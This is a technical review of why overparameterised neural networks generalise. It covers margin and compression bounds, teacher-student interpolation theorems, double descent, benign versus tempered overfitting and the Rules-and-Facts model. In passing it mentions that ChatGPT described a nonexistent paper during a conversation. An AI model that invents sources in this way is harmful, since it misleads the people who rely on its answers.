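Zhang and colleagues turned off weight decay and similar methods, which restrict the network to part of H, and the test accuracy of their small Inception network fell by only about three points. Any restriction that matters must therefore come mostly from the architecture or from training itself. Linear models show how training can restrict the fit. Gradient descent that starts from zero changes the weights only by adding multiples of the training inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one exact fit has this form, and it is the fit with the smallest weights. Zhang and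 colleagues didn't think this explained why some architectures generalise better than others.

### Bounds that use the trained weights

A guarantee can escape the argument by measuring the function that training reached instead of every function it might have reached. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved one of this kind. It uses the margin of each training example, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. For any γ above zero, the test error is at most

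(share of training examples with margin at most γ) + a term of order ‖X‖ · S · ln W / (γn),

up to logarithmic factors and a small term for the confidence level. Here W is the largest layer width, ‖X‖ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of the inputs, and S is the network's spectral complexity. The main factor in S multiplies together, layer by layer, the most that each layer's weights can stretch a vector. This product limits how fast the outputs can change with the input. Irregular labels make the outputs change quickly, as in the three-point example, where they needed much larger weights than the squares did.

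Scaling up a network's weights can increase the margin γ without changing any prediction. For example, doubling the weights of a three-layer ReLU network without biases multiplies every score and margin by 8. It also multiplies S by 8, so the ratio S/γ stays the same.

Bartlett and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet without regularisation on true and random labels to see whether the ratio distinguishes real learning from memorisation. On CIFAR-10, the raw margins looked much the same for both, but once divided by the spectral complexity, they were clearly smaller for random labels. During training, the limit on how fast the outputs can change as the inputs change kept growing even after the gap between test and training error had levelled off. Dividing this limit by the margin removed the growth. The ordinary length of the weight vector didn't follow the same pattern as the gap.

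These results answer the question that Zhang and colleagues raised, and Bartlett and colleagues agree with them that an analysis based only on the number of possible labellings is bound to fail. Bartlett and colleagues' own measure is better at ranking problems by difficulty than at predicting error rates, but the ranking is still rough. It rated CIFAR-100 with its true labels as hard as CIFAR-10 with random ones, although a network can learn to predict the true labels of CIFAR-100 with accuracy well above chance.

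### A limit on uniform convergence

Margin bounds still rely on uniform convergence, where one guarantee covers every function in some set at once. Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter argued in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) that this approach can fail even if the set contains only the classifiers that training produces. The following example works the same way as theirs.

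Each input has one signal coordinate, equal to 0.1 times its label of 1 or −1. It also has 10,000 noise coordinates, drawn independently from a normal distribution and scaled so that their squares add up to about 2. There are 100 training examples. The classifier's weight vector is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The predicted label is the sign of the dot product of the weight vector and the input.

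If we multiply each score by the correct label, a positive result means a correct prediction. On a new input, the signal contributes 100 · 0.1 · 0.1 = 1, and the noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the classifier is wrong about three times in ten million. On a training input, that input's own noise is part of the weight vector and adds another 2, for a total of about 3.

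If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training input but keep the signals and labels, the totals become about 1 − 2 = −1, so the classifier gets every example in the reversed dataset wrong. That dataset was exactly as likely to occur as the original. A uniform guarantee has to cover this classifier on nearly every dataset, including ones like the reversed set, where its error is 100%. The guarantee can therefore be no better than about 100%, even though the classifier's true error is close to zero.

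The result applies to guarantees that limit the difference between test and training error in both directions. It does not rule out a guarantee that only limits how far the test error can rise above the training error, because in the example the error on the reversed dataset is far above the test error.

### Bounds for compressible networks

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that older theory already contains suitable one-sided guarantees. One of them takes only a few lines to derive. Before looking at the data, assign each function h a positive number P(h) so that the numbers add up to at most 1. For any single function, the chance that the test error exceeds the training error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). Choose t separately for each function so that this chance equals δ · P(h). The chances then add up to at most δ, so with probability at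 least 1 − δ every function satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

The size of the set of functions doesn't appear in the bound. If we assign higher P(h) to functions with short descriptions, ln(1/P(h)) is at most C · ln 2 + 2 ln C for a trained network that compresses to C bits.

If a network fits the true labels of 50,000 images and can be compressed to 5,000 bits, its test error is at most about 19%, with 95% confidence. Random labels in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits, and a network that fits them all can't normally be compressed to less than that, so the formula gives a limit on test error above 100%. The architecture and the choice of P are the same in both cases, but the guarantee depends on the trained weights, which differ.

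PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea to a distribution of good weight settings, which saves the bits needed to single out one of them. Wilson reports that Dziugaite and Roy obtained a meaningful bound for networks trained on the true MNIST labels and a meaningless one for noisy labels. Lotfi and colleagues proved that a network with millions of weights had a test error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, with at least 95% probability.

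Wilson also argues that the behaviour isn't unique to deep networks. A polynomial of degree 150 can fit pure noise exactly. If the training loss penalises the coefficients of higher powers more heavily, the same polynomial fits simple data with a simple curve and uses the higher powers only when the data require them. A Gaussian process specifies how strongly outputs at different inputs should be correlated. One such model reproduced the results of Zhang and colleagues on partly corrupted labels. It fitted every training label, and its predictions on new images worsened steadily as the corruption increased.

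None of this contradicts the four steps above. The flexible polynomial also has a Rademacher complexity near 1, and Wilson agrees that neither this measure nor the VC dimension explains its good predictions. The dispute is over whether the experiments required a new theory. Wilson's examples are persuasive on that point, especially as Zhang and colleagues themselves found that Gaussian kernel methods generalised well without regularisation on small datasets. But a compression bound only limits the expected error of a network that has already been trained. It doesn't explain why training finds a compressible fit, and Wilson considers it an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger bias towards such fits.

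### Students that must equal their teacher

With teacher labels, an exact fit can sometimes guarantee correct predictions without any knowledge of how training found it. Emschwiller, Gamarnik and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks and Polynomial Regression*, proved this for networks with polynomial activation functions. Suppose the teacher and the student have L hidden layers and the same activation function, a polynomial of degree k. The student may be any amount wider than the teacher. If the inputs come from a continuous distribution and the student fits at least

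(d0 + k^L choose k^L)

examples exactly, then with probability 1 it equals the teacher on every possible input.

This holds because both networks compute polynomials of degree at most k^L. Their difference is also such a polynomial, and the formula gives the number of its coefficients. Fitting each training example makes the difference zero at one more point. With as many points as coefficients, in no special arrangement, all the coefficients must be zero.

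The smallest case with a curved activation function has one input, one hidden layer and degree 2, and the formula gives three examples. Let each unit compute (1 + wx)², and let the teacher be a single unit with w = 1 and an output weight of 1. Its labels at 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 4 and 9. A student with any number of units computes some quadratic A + Bx + Cx², and a fit requires

- A = 1
- A + B + C = 4
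- A + 2B + 4C = 9

The only solution is A = 1, B = 2 and C = 1, which is the teacher's function (1 + x)². The student's weights can still be quite different from the teacher's. For example, three units with w = 0, 2 and 3 and output weights of 1/3, 1 and −1/3 compute the same function. Two examples wouldn't be enough, because 1 + 3x also fits the first two labels but gives 7 at x = 2 instead of 9.

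This student is an exception to the first step of the argument from random labels. With 1,000 units it has 2,000 weights, but it can only compute quadratics, which fit four random real-valued labels with probability zero. So when a polynomial student exactly fits more examples than the formula requires, that is evidence that the labels follow a rule. The required number grows quickly with depth. With 100 inputs and a quadratic activation function, it is 5,151 examples for one hidden layer and about 4.6 million for two.

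Emschwiller and colleagues extended the result to ReLU and sigmoid networks by approximating them with polynomials, but only for networks in which the absolute values of the weights into each unit add up to at most 1, as do those of the output weights. These limits prevent the student from memorising irregular labels. If two inputs differ by at most 0.1 in every coordinate, the student's outputs can't differ by more than 0.1, so it can't fit labels of 1 and −1 to them. With enough examples, any student that meets these limits and fits the training set exactly is accurate to within a chosen error, whatever its width. The number of examples required is impractical, since its formula includes a factor of at least d0⁹⁶, so the theorem is useful mainly for showing that width need not matter.

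If the weights are unbounded, a ReLU student's function can include a narrow spike between two training inputs without any change to the training outputs. So for every finite training set, some students fit the data but predict incorrectly on other inputs, and the remaining question is how common these students are.

### Typical fits to a teacher's labels

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) studies "guess and check", which redraws all of a student network's weights at random until the network fits every training label. A teacher assigns each training input one of two labels. Let p be the probability that a randomly drawn student computes exactly the teacher's function.

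Such a student turns up after about 1/p draws, so the procedure in effect chooses from about 1/p functions drawn without looking at the training set. A function with a test error above ε fits n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). The chance that any of the 1/p functions does so is then at most about e^(−εn)/p, which becomes small once εn is well above ln(1/p). The full theorem states that the test error is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

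n > (ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε.

A narrow teacher makes p surprisingly large. Suppose each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, and the network has one hidden layer and no biases. As before, a student of width d1 can copy a teacher of width M and give its spare units output weights of zero, so the spare units' hidden weights can take any values. Copying the teacher therefore fixes only d0·M + d1 weights, and p is at least Q^−(d0·M + d1).

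A student with 100 inputs and 1,000 units has 101,000 weights, but copying a teacher with 2 units fixes only 1,200 of them. If each weight can take four values, about 16,700 examples guarantee a test error below 10% with 95% probability. Counting every setting of the student's weights as a separate function would raise that number to about 1.4 million. With 20,000 examples, the share of fits to a given training set that have a test error of 10% or more is almost certainly below 10⁻²⁴.

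Random labels break the assumption of a narrow teacher. Any network that fits the training labels could count as their teacher, but it would be very improbable. A random network fits n coin-toss labels with an average probability of 1/2ⁿ, so ln(1/p) is typically at least about 0.69n. The theorem would then require n to exceed 0.69n/ε, which is impossible for any ε below 69%.

*Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi, 2025) covers the case where labels and weights are real numbers. It proves that a fit drawn at random from all exact fits equals the teacher with probability 1, given at least D − T + 1 training examples. Here D is the number of student weights, and T is the dimension of the set of weight settings that reproduce the teacher everywhere.

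Each example adds an equation that removes at least one dimension from the set of wrong fits, so after n examples that set has at most D − n dimensions. The correct settings satisfy every equation, so their set keeps all T dimensions. Once D − n is less than T, the wrong fits have zero volume within the set of all settings that fit the examples, just as a curve on a surface has zero area.

For networks with one hidden layer, this gives almost the same number of examples as the theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues. With the same widths as before and biases added, the student has 102,001 parameters, and 1,204 examples are enough. The two numbers are close because both theorems rely on a student that copies the teacher's units and switches off its other units.

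The theorem assumes noiseless labels, continuously distributed inputs, a realisable target and an analytic activation function such as the sigmoid or tanh. ReLU isn't analytic, and even a one-unit ReLU network can fit the training set and still predict wrongly. Suppose the teacher outputs zero on all of [−1, 1] and the training inputs are 0.4 and 0.8. The student max(0, 0.2 − x) fits both labels but outputs 0.7 at −0.5. Small changes to its weights leave the fit intact, so wrong fits like this one make up a positive share of all fits. More examples shrink that share, but never to zero.

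With random labels, the target isn't realisable, so no setting of the weights is correct on every input. New examples still remove dimensions from the set of settings that fit the training data. By the earlier dimension count, we can't expect an exact fit once n exceeds the number of weights.

Yoshida and colleagues tested the theorem on deep linear networks, which have no activation function and satisfy its assumptions. The teacher had two inputs, five hidden units and 21 weights and biases, so 22 examples should be enough for students of any size. The students had two, four and six layers with ten units in each hidden layer. For each size of training set, they used guess and check to find 1,000 students with training losses of at most 0.01. The students' test losses were consistent with the limit of 22 examples, though not exactly zero because the students fit the training set only approximately.

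This is a weak test of the limit. A linear network with two inputs computes a function with only three coefficients, however many layers it has, so three examples in general position determine it. We would expect low test losses at 22 examples even without the theorem.

It is also uncertain how closely ordinary training resembles a random draw from the exact fits. Buzaglo and colleagues cite experiments by Chiang and colleagues in which guess and check generalised as well as stochastic gradient descent, but guess and check is practical only for up to a few dozen examples. *Deep learning* (2021) instead assumes, as a working hypothesis, that training algorithms favour some exact fits over others. If so, a theorem about typical fits may not apply to the fit that training finds.

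### Transformers with room to memorise a table

Song and Ye studied ordinary training on division modulo a prime p, a task where a network could either memorise the labels or learn a rule. Here a/b is the number whose product with b leaves remainder a when divided by p. Modulo 7, for example, 3/5 is 2, because 5 · 2 = 10 and 10 − 7 = 3. A complete table has p(p − 1) entries. They trained small transformers on a random half of the entries and used the other half to test whether the networks had learned to divide.

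Networks on such tasks often show "grokking", in which they reach near-perfect training accuracy well before their test accuracy catches up. A network with enough capacity to store the training labels does not always show this delay. With p = 107, the 5,671 training labels contain about 38,400 bits. About 49,000 weights could store them at the capacity Song and Ye measured on random labels, 0.785 bits per weight. A network with 137,000 weights reached high test accuracy with no delay in at least one of ten runs.

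Song and Ye explain this as a race between generalisation and memorisation, and they measured how long each takes. The generalisation time is the number of epochs until accuracy on the held-out half of the table reaches 99%. To measure memorisation alone, they trained the same network on random labels with the same total number of bits and recorded when its training accuracy reached 99%. They did this for ten primes from 97 to 139 and many network sizes, with ten runs per combination.

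The results for a network with N weights roughly followed these formulas:

- generalisation time ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ · p^(−0.452) · N^(−1.11)
- memorisation time ≈ 2.94 · e^(15.5f)

Here f is the share of the network's estimated capacity that the labels would fill. For p = 107 and 137,000 weights, the formulas give about 190 epochs to generalise and 750 to memorise. Doubling the number of weights roughly halves the generalisation time, to 90 epochs, but also halves f and cuts the memorisation time to about 47. The smaller network should therefore generalise before it memorises, and the larger one should do the reverse.

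To test this, Song and Ye found the smallest network in which all ten runs reached 99% training accuracy before 98% test accuracy. They compared the size of this network, the onset, with the size at which the two measured times crossed. Across the ten primes, the two sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, and the crossing predicted the onset better than the prime or the estimated capacity did alone. But the onset typically had about 32% fewer weights than the crossing, so the crossing is better for ranking the onsets than for predicting their exact sizes.

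A network's capacity to memorise a dataset therefore doesn't show that the network does so when the data have structure. Zhang and colleagues' image networks fit random labels, which shows what they can store when there is no rule to learn, but not how they fit true labels. Small transformers provide further evidence, since for several primes the smallest ones with near-perfect training and test accuracy had slightly fewer weights than they would have needed to store the training labels.

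Some measurement details weaken the comparison. The generalisation time and the delay come from the same training runs, so the crossing isn't an independent prediction. Near the onset, the shortest delays were often only one to five epochs, far less than in dramatic cases of grokking. Song and Ye measured training accuracy during each epoch with dropout on, but test accuracy afterwards with dropout off. When they measured training accuracy on random labels after each epoch with dropout off, memorisation appeared 2 to 14 times faster. Measuring training accuracy this way on the division task could turn some of the zero delays into positive ones.

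The formulas also gave a prediction for primes outside the original range. In very large networks, the memorisation time levels off while the generalisation time keeps falling, so the two curves cross a second time. As p increases, the crossings move closer together and meet at about p = 168 (95% interval 149 to 193). Beyond that point, no network size should show a delay in every run. Song and Ye found five exceptions, at p = 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199.

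Changing the training settings gave less clear results. When Song and Ye varied weight decay, they could locate both the onset and the crossing in only 19 of 42 cases. The rank correlation was 0.81, but the crossing did not detectably improve a prediction based on the prime and the weight decay. They had 6 usable cases out of 25 when they varied the learning rate, and 5 out of 15 when they varied the scale of the initial weights.

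## Labels that are partly a rule and partly random

The theorems about students that fit a teacher's labels assume that every label is correct. Most real datasets contain some wrong labels, and a network that interpolates has to fit those too. We can't measure the harm this does with clean labels from a realisable teacher, because they contain no errors to fit, or with random classes, because there is no rule for the network to learn.

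Suppose a share ε of the labels is random and the rest follow a rule. Fitting the random labels could make the network mispredict inputs it would otherwise get right. Zhang and colleagues saw this with partially corrupted labels, but they used only one size of training set, so their result doesn't show whether more data would correct these errors.

### Why the error peaks where a fit is barely possible

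The interpolation threshold is the point at which a model can only just fit its training set exactly. As a model grows, its test error often falls, rises to a peak near this threshold, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent.

A linear model with two weights shows where the peak comes from. Suppose the rule is y = x₁, so the correct weights are 1 and 0, and the training inputs are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). Noise changes the labels from 1 and 1 to 1.1 and 0.9. The only exact fit now has weights 1.1 and −2. The inputs differ only by 0.1 in the second coordinate, so the second weight has to be −2 to fit the 0.2 drop between the labels. An error of 0.1 in each label therefore produces an error of 2 in the second weight.

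With a third input coordinate that is unrelated to the rule and takes the values 0 and 1, many sets of weights fit the labels exactly. Gradient descent from zero finds the smallest weights that do, about 1.1, −0.02 and −0.2. If the coordinates of new inputs are independent with variance 1, the excess error (the squared error beyond the unavoidable noise) is the squared distance from the correct weights. Adding the third coordinate reduces this error from 4.01 to 0.05.

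The same thing happens in larger models. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, kept the number of weights at d0 and varied the number of examples n. With correct weights of total length 1 and noise of variance σ², the excess error is approximately

- (1 − n/d0) + σ² · n/(d0 − n) when n is below d0
- σ² · d0/(n − d0) when n is above d0.

For 1,000 weights, this gives:

| Examples | Excess error, σ = 0.1 | Excess error, no noise |
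|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 900 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 990 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 1,010 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1,100 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0 |

A model that always outputs zero has an excess error of 1, so the fitted model is no better than that at 990 examples, although it was far better at 900. Near the threshold, each new input is almost a combination of the earlier ones. The model has to fit all the noise in the new label using the small part of the input that is new, which requires large weights.

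We can also cross the threshold by adding weights. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, explain that the second descent occurs in this case because the smallest exact fit can spread over more coordinates and become smaller still. However, when the coordinates are independent and equally variable, a well-chosen penalty on the weights always gives a lower error than the smallest exact fit. The exception they found is a model in which every coordinate is a noisy measurement of the same few hidden factors. There the error keeps falling as coordinates are added, and in very large models the best penalty shrinks to zero.

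For n examples with K outputs each, the threshold under squared loss lies near Kn weights rather than n, according to *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022), and redundant inputs or weights can move it further. A peak can also occur without wrong labels. In *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting*, d'Ascoli and Sagun (2020) found two separate peaks in noisy regression. The peak where n equals the input dimension comes only from label noise. The peak where n equals the number of weights remains without noise, because the fit there is also extremely sensitive to the random initial weights. The random-feature networks of Aguirre-López and colleagues had a peak of this second type with clean polynomial labels.

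*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports the same pattern in networks trained on modular arithmetic with some wrong answers mixed in. Double descent appeared with different activation functions, noise levels and optimisers. Past the threshold, larger networks predicted better even though they had fitted every wrong answer. Networks below the threshold often gave the true answer to training questions that had wrong labels.

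Part of the peak seems to come from using a single trained network rather than averaging several. With 20% label noise, *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) found a peak in the test loss of individual networks, but not in the loss of the averaged prediction of several networks sampled by a noisy form of gradient descent. Individual networks still had a peak when the labels were fully random. Loss can rise while accuracy stays at chance, because confident mistakes add more to the loss. There is still no complete theory for deep networks, according to the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026).

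### Hiding the noise

Overfitting is benign if a model fits noisy labels exactly and its test error still approaches the lowest possible value as the training set grows. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* when this happens for a linear model, taking the exact fit with the smallest weights. The inputs should vary strongly in a few directions, which carry the rule, and slightly in many more directions than there are examples. The model can then use the directions of slight variation to fit the noise, with little effect on new predictions.

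To make this exact, list the variances of the inputs in decreasing order, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, and split them after the first k. Here k is the smallest number for which the remaining variances add up to at least a constant times n · λₖ₊₁. If k is well below n, the noise raises the test error by an amount of the order of

σ² · (k/n + n/R), where R = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ², with both sums over i > k.

R is the effective number of low-variance directions, which equals their actual number when their variances are all equal. Overfitting is benign if k/n and n/R both shrink to zero and the sum of the variances in all directions, divided by the largest variance, becomes small compared with n. The last condition keeps the fit from distorting the rule.

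With 1,000 examples, ten directions of variance 1 and 100,000 of variance 0.0001, k/n and n/R are both 0.01. We can check the second term directly. The low-variance coordinates of each input have a total squared length of about 10, so adding η/10 times those coordinates to the weights raises the output at that input by about η, enough to fit its noise. A new input's low-variance coordinates are unrelated to these, so the same correction changes its output by only about 0.003η. A thousand such corrections with random signs add up to about 0.1σ, and the square of that is about 0.01σ², which matches the second term.

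If the list of variances stays fixed while n grows, overfitting is benign only if the variances fall like 1/i, with an extra logarithmic factor that is just enough to keep their sum finite. It is not benign if they fall as 1/iᵃ for any a above 1. If the number of directions grows faster than n, overfitting is benign for a far wider range of variances.

Later work has found similar limits elsewhere. A Nadaraya–Watson interpolator predicts a weighted average of the training labels, with weights that fall as a power of distance. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) shows that its overfitting is benign only when this power equals the number of input dimensions. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the linear theory to other ways of measuring the size of the linear model's weights, and finds that results can be very different for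 Gaussian and non-Gaussian inputs. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all results showing benign overfitting in neural networks need many more input dimensions than examples, and finds harmful overfitting when the dimension is fixed.

### Between harmless and useless

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, argued that most interpolating networks belong to a middle category, which they called tempered. They sorted methods by what happens to the test error as n grows without limit:

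| Overfitting | Test error approaches | Example with one input variable |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | The lowest possible value | Nadaraya–Watson with the right power |
| Tempered | A higher value, but finite and better than chance | Straight lines between neighbouring points |
| Catastrophic | Chance for classes, infinity for real-valued labels | One polynomial through all n points |

When straight lines connect neighbouring training points, a new input lies a fraction t of the way between two training inputs, so the noise in its prediction has variance (t² + (1−t)²)σ². Averaged over t, this is ⅔σ². More data brings the neighbours closer together but doesn't reduce this average.

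Mallinar and colleagues derived the three categories for kernel regression, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, called the kernel. The kernel's eigenvalues play the same role as the variances above. If they fall as 1/iᵃ with a above 1 and there is no penalty, the total test error approaches aσ², so the excess is (a − 1)σ². Very wide ReLU networks in the lazy regime have a = 1 + 1/d0 for inputs on a sphere, where d0 is the sphere's own dimension, so their overfitting is tempered and becomes milder as d0 grows. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues fall faster than any power, and its overfitting is catastrophic. A fixed positive penalty makes overfitting benign for either kernel.

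This derivation is approximate, but it can be checked against straight-line interpolation. With one input variable, the Laplace kernel, whose similarity falls exponentially with distance, has a = 2 and approaches straight-line interpolation as n grows. The formula predicts the correct category but overestimates the excess error, giving σ² when the true value is ⅔σ².

The evidence for trained networks is experimental. Mallinar and colleagues flipped a share of the training labels in CIFAR-10 and trained a large convolutional network to separate animals from vehicles. As the training set grew, the error on correctly labelled test images settled above zero, and it was higher when they flipped more labels. Across their classification experiments, the test error approached roughly the share of flipped labels. Their datasets were of moderate size, and they couldn't test the limit of infinite training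 data.

Networks that learned to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart in photographs of house numbers came close to zero test error despite the flipped labels when training stopped at the best moment, but not when it continued until they fit every training label. In a regression experiment where the labels were a constant plus noise, the test error fell almost to its minimum early in training, then rose once the training error dropped below the noise level, which is only possible by fitting the noise.

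The damage is concentrated around the mislabelled images. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) examined networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels. Large networks gave the assigned label throughout a sizeable neighbourhood of each training image, whether that label was right or wrong.

How much a model has memorized doesn't distinguish benign from tempered overfitting, since both kinds of model have fitted the same labels. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) measures the memorized noise in bits. If 10% of two-class labels are flipped at random, each label contains 0.47 bits of noise, and every interpolator has to store all of it. A benign interpolator expresses none of that noise at new inputs, while a tempered one expresses a fixed fraction.

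*Deep lifts* (2026) gives an upper bound on the error of random fits like those produced by guess and check. When the share of corrupted labels stays fixed, the bound stops improving at about ε times the student's width, up to logarithmic factors. This is consistent with tempered overfitting, but the actual error could be smaller.

### Scoring the rule and the exceptions separately

All of these studies treat the random labels as a nuisance. In the Rules-and-Facts model, Farné and colleagues instead treat them as facts the learner should remember, like the past tense of an irregular verb. Zdeborová came upon the idea in a conversation with ChatGPT, after it had described a nonexistent paper on the subject.

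The inputs are Gaussian with d0 coordinates. With probability 1 − ε, an example gets its label from a linear teacher, as the sign of a weighted sum of the coordinates. With probability ε, the label is a coin toss, and the example is a "fact". The learner doesn't know which labels are which. From its side, the facts are ordinary label noise, and since half of them agree with the teacher by luck, ε = 0.1 means that about 5% of the labels are wrong. The difference is in the scoring, which has two parts:

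- Rule error: the share of new inputs on which the learner disagrees with the teacher.
- Recall error: the share of facts in the training set that the learner gets wrong.

In the limit of large n and d0, the results depend on ε and on α = n/d0, the number of examples per input coordinate. At ε = 0, the task is the classical problem of learning from a teacher perceptron, and the lowest possible rule error falls as about 0.44/α when α is large. At ε = 1, the labels carry no information about the rule, so rule error is 50% and the only remaining question is how many labels the learner can fit. A linear learner can fit them up to Gardner's limit of α = 2.

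Between these cases, a linear learner has to trade accuracy on the rule against recall of the facts. If it matches the teacher exactly, it gets half of the facts wrong. To recall more of them, it has to turn its weights away from the teacher's. A penalty of strength λ on the squared weights controls this trade-off. Lowering λ improves recall, but the rule error is lowest at an intermediate λ.

The linear learner's rule error also peaks. With squared loss, no penalty and ε = 0.1, the formulas of Farné and colleagues give a rule error of 36% at α = 0.5, 50% at α = 1 and 24.5% at α = 2. At the threshold, α = 1, the learner fits every label but predicts the rule no better than chance. This happens even at ε = 0, because the squared loss requires outputs of exactly 1 or −1, which a linear function of Gaussian inputs doesn't produce, and the mismatch acts as noise.

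### A kernel with room for both

Kernel methods can escape most of this trade-off. The kernels here depend only on the normalised inner product ρ of two inputs, which is 1 for an input compared with itself and close to 0 for two independent inputs in high dimensions. As a result, only two numbers describing the kernel K matter:

- μ₁² = K′(0), its slope at zero
- μ⋆² = K(1) − K(0) − K′(0), the amount by which K(1) exceeds the straight line through that slope.

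The slope μ₁² lets the learner pick up a linear rule from many examples at once. The surplus μ⋆² appears only when an input is compared with itself, so the learner can use it to memorize random labels, correcting the output at one training example without affecting predictions elsewhere.

The surplus has a second effect. In the equations for new inputs, it adds to the penalty, so the kernel method predicts like a linear learner whose penalty is λ + μ⋆². For squared loss, the lowest rule error requires

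λ + μ⋆² = μ₁² · (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1).

If the kernel's surplus equals the right-hand side, the best λ is zero, and the learner recalls every fact while predicting the rule as well as any of these kernels can with squared loss. If the surplus is smaller, the learner needs a positive λ to predict the rule that well, which reduces recall. A larger surplus keeps the rule error above its minimum whatever λ is. The ideal ratio μ⋆²/μ₁² is larger when there are more facts, rising from 0.94 at ε = 0.1 to 5.3 at ε = 0.5.

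The ReLU kernel, which corresponds to an infinitely wide random-feature network, has a ratio of only 0.36. For ε = 0.1 and α = 2/(1 − ε), or about 2.2, the formulas for squared loss give:

| Learner | Penalty | Rule error | Recall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Nearly zero | 22.9% | 19.6% |
| Linear | Best for the rule | 20.8% | 24.4% |
| ReLU kernel | Nearly zero | 21.2% | 0% |
| ReLU kernel | Best for the rule | 20.8% | 1.3% |
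| Kernel with the ideal ratio | Nearly zero | 20.8% | 0% |

One predictor can therefore store arbitrary exceptions and follow a rule with almost no harm to either. This does not mean that interpolation is the best way to learn the rule. No method can have a rule error below 20.08% on these data. Of the learners that Farné and colleagues compared at this setting, the ReLU kernel with the hinge loss came closest, at 20.31%, but its penalty was tuned for the rule and its recall was not perfect. The hinge loss stops penalising an example once its score is on the correct side by a margin of 1. For this loss, no kernel combined perfect recall with the lowest rule error.

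With more data, the lowest possible rule error falls in proportion to 1/α, but the rule error of kernels with squared loss falls only in proportion to 1/√α, with or without a penalty. Numerical results suggest the same slower rate for the hinge loss. It is not known whether any network can reach the 1/α rate and still recall the facts.

### Cats, dogs and randomly labelled cars

Farné and colleagues built a similar task from CIFAR-10. Cats have the label 1, dogs have −1, and each automobile has a random label. In the main experiment, they trained on 6,144 images, of which 1,228 were automobiles, and used 2,000 new images of cats and dogs to test whether the network had learned the rule.

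They trained convolutional networks of two and four layers, with about 2.7 million weights each, on all the labels without a penalty. They then froze everything except the output layer and refitted that layer with many different penalties. Refitting only the output layer is a convex problem, so every refit reached its best possible loss. As a control, they refitted the output layer of a two-layer network whose hidden weights were still random in the same way.

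With random hidden weights, the familiar trade-off appeared, and the output layer that was best on cats and dogs failed to reproduce the labels of a substantial share of the automobiles. Training the two-layer network improved both scores but didn't remove the trade-off. In the four-layer network, the output layer with the lowest test error still reproduced every automobile's label. Learned features can thus support both learning the rule and memorizing the random labels, as the ideal kernel does, though the experiment doesn't show how training finds such features or whether depth is the reason. All five runs used the same images and the same random labels. The researchers also trained whole networks with different penalties and saw the same tendency, but several of those runs ended before the loss had levelled off.

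This task is easier than the Gaussian model in one respect. In the Gaussian model, facts and rule-following examples come from the same distribution, so storing a fact can mean contradicting the rule at a nearby point. In this task, all the facts are images of cars, so a network that can tell cars from animals can store the cars' labels without disturbing the boundary between cats and dogs. Random labels on some of the cats and dogs would be a harder test.

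## What carries over to natural data and larger networks

The test with cats, dogs and automobiles is unusual because it repeated a synthetic experiment on photographs. Most results so far assume independent input coordinates, a small fully connected network, labels from a known rule and a training loss of exactly zero. Natural data and large networks often break all these assumptions at once, so it helps to relax them one at a time.

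### Inputs with fewer dimensions than pixels

The pixels of a photograph are far from independent. By published estimates, MNIST digits have 784 pixels but vary in only about 14 dimensions, and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 numbers but vary in about 35. Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks*, designed artificial data with this property, which they called the hidden manifold model. It makes each example in three steps:

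1. Draw D hidden coordinates independently from a normal distribution.
2. Set each of the d0 input coordinates to xᵢ = f(uᵢ), where uᵢ is a fixed weighted sum of the hidden coordinates, scaled to have variance 1, and f is a fixed nonlinear function.
3. Apply a teacher to the hidden coordinates to get the label.

The student receives only the inputs x, which are correlated and not Gaussian, but it often learns as if they were Gaussian. Suppose f outputs only the sign of uᵢ. We can write that sign as 0.80·uᵢ plus a remainder with variance 0.36 that is uncorrelated with uᵢ. A hidden unit sums many such inputs, and the sum of many weakly correlated terms is approximately Gaussian, so the remainders act like independent noise.

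Goldt and colleagues call this the Gaussian equivalence property. When d0 and D are both large and the student and teacher have few hidden units, the sums that enter those units are jointly Gaussian, so only their means and covariances affect the error. The student's weights must not align too closely with the weights that generated the inputs, and must be spread over many coordinates. In the example above, a unit that read a single coordinate would receive only 1 or −1, so its input would be far from Gaussian. The analysis also assumes that training uses each example once, so that the current weights are independent of the next example.

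A single training run closely followed the equations in a setup with 10,000 input coordinates, 100 hidden coordinates, and two units each in the teacher and student. *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks* (2020) extended the approach to realistic images produced by deeper generative networks.

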